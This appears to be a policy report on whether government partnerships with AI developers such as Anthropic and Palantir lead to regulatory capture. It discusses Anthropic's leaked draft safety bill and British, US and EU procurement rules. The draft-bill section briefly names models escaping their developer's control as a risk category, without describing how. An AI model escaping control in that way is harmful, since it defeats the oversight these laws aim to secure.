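The political philosopher Michael Walzer held that in a just society, an advantage in one sphere of life, such as wealth, should not become an advantage in another. Tamar Sharon, a philosopher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, applies this idea to technology companies. In *Blind-sided by privacy?* (2020), Sharon accepted that Apple and Google had a legitimate advantage in making digital products, but argued that this advantage gave them illegitimate access to health policy.

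Her example is the tool that the two companies launched in April 2020 to help phones warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Privacy experts praised it for revealing little about users. But according to PublicSpaces' *Thinking beyond privacy*, the companies gave up the data and became indispensable to health authorities during a crisis. Britain abandoned its own centralised design that June and adopted theirs. A debate only about privacy would have missed this shift in power. *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine* adds that the companies had no expertise in public health.

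Sharon's argument explains why strict limits on patient data do not settle the dispute about Palantir, which may still learn a great deal about how hospitals work. It is less helpful for deciding which partnerships to refuse, because almost every supplier brings skills from elsewhere. A firm that builds a hospital, for example, does not gain authority over health care. Sharon (2021) criticised the simpler view that markets and medicine should be kept entirely apart. According to a University of Amsterdam summary (2022), she makes the more modest claim that crossing from one sphere to another should be a "red flag" that prompts closer study.

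Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University is more concerned with who is accountable for this power. In *Public Actors Without Public Values*, Taylor (2021) argued that people increasingly cannot avoid technology firms, which now act on whole populations. This could lead to domination, which political philosophers understand as being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly. Taylor concluded that business ethics and private law were not designed to decide when a company may legitimately act on the public.

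The cases offer some support for this. A contract gives a ministry rights against its supplier, but seldom gives any to the patient whose record is transferred or the person whose photograph a soldier uploads. The usual reply is that the company only follows the public body's instructions, and voters can hold that body to account. This is a good answer where officials can see and direct what the supplier does, but it fails where the people affected have no vote, as in the Israeli case.

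### The case for partnership

Officials need to understand AI systems to govern them, and few have built a large model. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) describes economic research that treats lobbying partly as a way to give policymakers expertise they lack the knowledge or time to gather themselves. Wei and colleagues also consider industry participation important to policymaking. Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, notes in a policy brief that regulators struggle to match private salaries and that only people close to the most advanced systems may be able to anticipate their risks.

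A poorly informed government can regulate badly as well as weakly. In a comment on a bipartisan AI bill in Congress, the Institute for Law & AI described a government that was apparently caught by surprise and improvised a heavy-handed response, using powers not designed for frontier AI and giving the affected company no due process. The June order that cut off access to two of Anthropic's models fits this description. But the government issued that order despite having a testing agreement with Anthropic, so a partnership does not guarantee that the officials who act will be well informed.

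Keeping developers at a distance would not make a regulator neutral either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture can happen without corruption, and that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and much of health care. These groups could try to use an AI regulator to protect themselves, and would face less opposition if officials refused to talk to developers.

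Competition gives the state some protection, as the federal discounts on AI licences and the Pentagon's move away from Claude suggest. Developers also disagree about policy. Anthropic broke with other technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, while a rival committee planned to spend $125 million on supporters of lighter regulation.

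But competition does little to check interests that suppliers share. Eight companies accepted "lawful operational use" on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the department could replace the one that refused. Competition is also weaker among platforms such as Palantir's than among AI models.

The argument that partnerships build government expertise is stronger for some partnerships than for others. Officials learn what a model can do and how it fails under a testing agreement, while staff with a one-dollar licence learn to use a chatbot, which is little help in writing safety rules. Officials can also learn without buying anything. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding, while Mila warns that each existing way of sharing knowledge has a flaw. Secondments, for example, build skill but raise fears of a revolving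 door.

### What would show capture

Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching one group's wishes is not proof of capture, because the rule may simply be a good one. Proving capture through a partnership would require showing that a rule or an enforcement decision moved away from the public interest, that the developer worked to move it, and that the partnership helped it do so.

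| Route | What would show capture | What the cases provide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Officials adopt a developer's claim against better evidence | Developers choose which models British testers see, but the testers still published embarrassing findings |
| Staff movement | A decision favours a past or future employer | The head of the US testing institute later joined Anthropic, and there is no known decision that she bent in its favour |
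| Dependence | A regulator holds back because the state needs the product | The NHS extended Palantir's contract for lack of a replacement, but the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic while still using Claude |
| Agenda-setting | A draft rule weakens after private contact with a partner | The General Services Administration (GSA) softened its AI contract clause after suppliers objected in public, and no document ties Britain's missing AI bill to its partners |

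Of the ways partnerships might weaken oversight, government dependence on developers has the best evidence. But it affected a purchasing decision, and nobody has shown that it weakened a safety rule or an investigation. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is evidence against a simple version of this theory, since being a valued supplier did not protect the company. It also suggests that the government can put pressure on developers.

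The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because proof would usually consist of emails, minutes or private drafts. Outsiders rarely see these, though they did see one in October 2026.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The main bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

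*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

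Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft also would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators later or define what makes a model safe.

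Under the draft, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is under existing law. Hashim did find improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

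*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices. He promised to rewrite the section on state law, which he called "not precise enough", to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he accepted that it was probably time to look at them again. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking in an emergency, but also to guard against abuse of that power.

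Cimino added that the bill would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account, in which no other agency could suspend a model. Mowshowitz still thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because AI accidents may be irreversible. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

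In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to override state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The draft fell short of that position. On 7 December, chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledged that the wording on state law was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said he had not read the text and that his team had gone further than intended by producing a complete document.

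Hashim attributed the draft to a company that wanted to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. This is plausible, since a requirement to go to court first would have protected Anthropic from the unpublished June order. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable safeguard against such orders. The one-sided list of harms is much harder to defend, because it would bias every case towards the developer.

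The episode is clear evidence that a developer tried to set the agenda and that lawmakers turned to it for expertise. It is poor evidence that partnerships cause capture, because nobody has shown that Anthropic's government contracts gave it access to those congressional offices, and Congress has not passed the bill. Anthropic also agreed to change the draft within days of its publication, which is a good argument for publishing such drafts routinely.

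### The rules on buying and using AI

Capture is not an offence in itself. The rules in force mostly govern how public bodies buy AI and what they disclose about it.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda. M-25-22, on buying AI, applies to purchases that agencies have opened since the start of October 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. Suppliers may not train commercial or public models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. Agencies must also seek terms that let them move their data and models to another supplier. M-25-21, on using AI, covers "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect a person's benefits or medical care. Agencies had until April 2026 to start testing these systems before use, monitoring them and giving people a way to appeal. A third memorandum, in December 2025, added the requirements on political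 neutrality that GSA later wrote into its own clause.

These budget-office memoranda protect data used under a one-dollar licence and should make it easier for an agency to leave the vendor, but they do not limit the price in the second year. They exempt national security systems, so they do not cover the Pentagon's classified networks. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a high-impact system, and outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce the memoranda.

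Britain's *Procurement Act 2023*, which took effect on 24 February 2025, deals more directly with privileged access. Buyers must look for conflicts of interest, including those of ministers involved in a purchase, and take reasonable steps to remove those conflicts. If early talks give a supplier an unfair advantage that the buyer cannot remove, the buyer must exclude that supplier. For most contracts worth over £5 million, the buyer must also publish the contract, with permitted redactions, and at least three measures of the supplier's performance.

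The rule on early talks could affect companies that have signed memoranda with the government, although a department might argue that general cooperation is not preparation for a particular purchase. The Act mostly does not cover memoranda and free pilots. Palantir's main NHS contract is still under the older rules because NHS England began that purchase before the Act took effect.

A separate British scheme, the algorithmic transparency recording standard, covers tools whether or not the government paid for them. Departments publish a record of what each tool does, who supplies it and how staff use the results. Since 2024 the government has required these records for central government tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. The standard was designed for tools like the GOV.UK assistant. However, the requirement is not statutory,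 departments can withhold sensitive details, and hospital trusts do not have to take part.

Under the EU's *AI Act*, public bodies that use "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives benefits, must assign trained people to oversee them, keep their logs, assess their effects on fundamental rights and register their use in an EU database. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 move the date to December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 for many older systems. None of the public bodies in the eight cases is in the EU, so for them the Act is mainly an example of what a stricter law would require.

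Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act, because the EU treaties leave national security to member states. The same model could therefore be exempt in an army headquarters but covered in a benefits office. A system that serves both purposes is not exempt when civilian officials use it. Privacy International calls the separation between military and civilian uses "largely artificial" and fears that practices developed in secret military work will spread to civilian government.

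### Model clauses and compliance

Public buyers in Europe can also copy ready-made contract terms. An expert network supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, developed from clauses the city of Amsterdam wrote for its own suppliers. It has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The supplier agrees to manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs and let the buyer audit it. The full version would have given a hospital a much stronger contract than the Royal Free had in 2015. But the clauses are voluntary, and the buyer must write its own terms on price, liability and much of the intellectual property. There appears to be no public count of the contracts that use them.

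Compliance with disclosure rules has been patchy where auditors and legislators have checked. In a National Audit Office survey published in March 2024, 32 of 87 British public bodies said they had deployed AI. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that by January 2025 the government had published only 33 records under the transparency standard, almost a year after making it mandatory for departments. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies that had submitted inventories of their AI uses had given incomplete or inaccurate information. None of these checks tested whether suppliers kept their promises, for example by tracing what happened to the data that agencies gave them.
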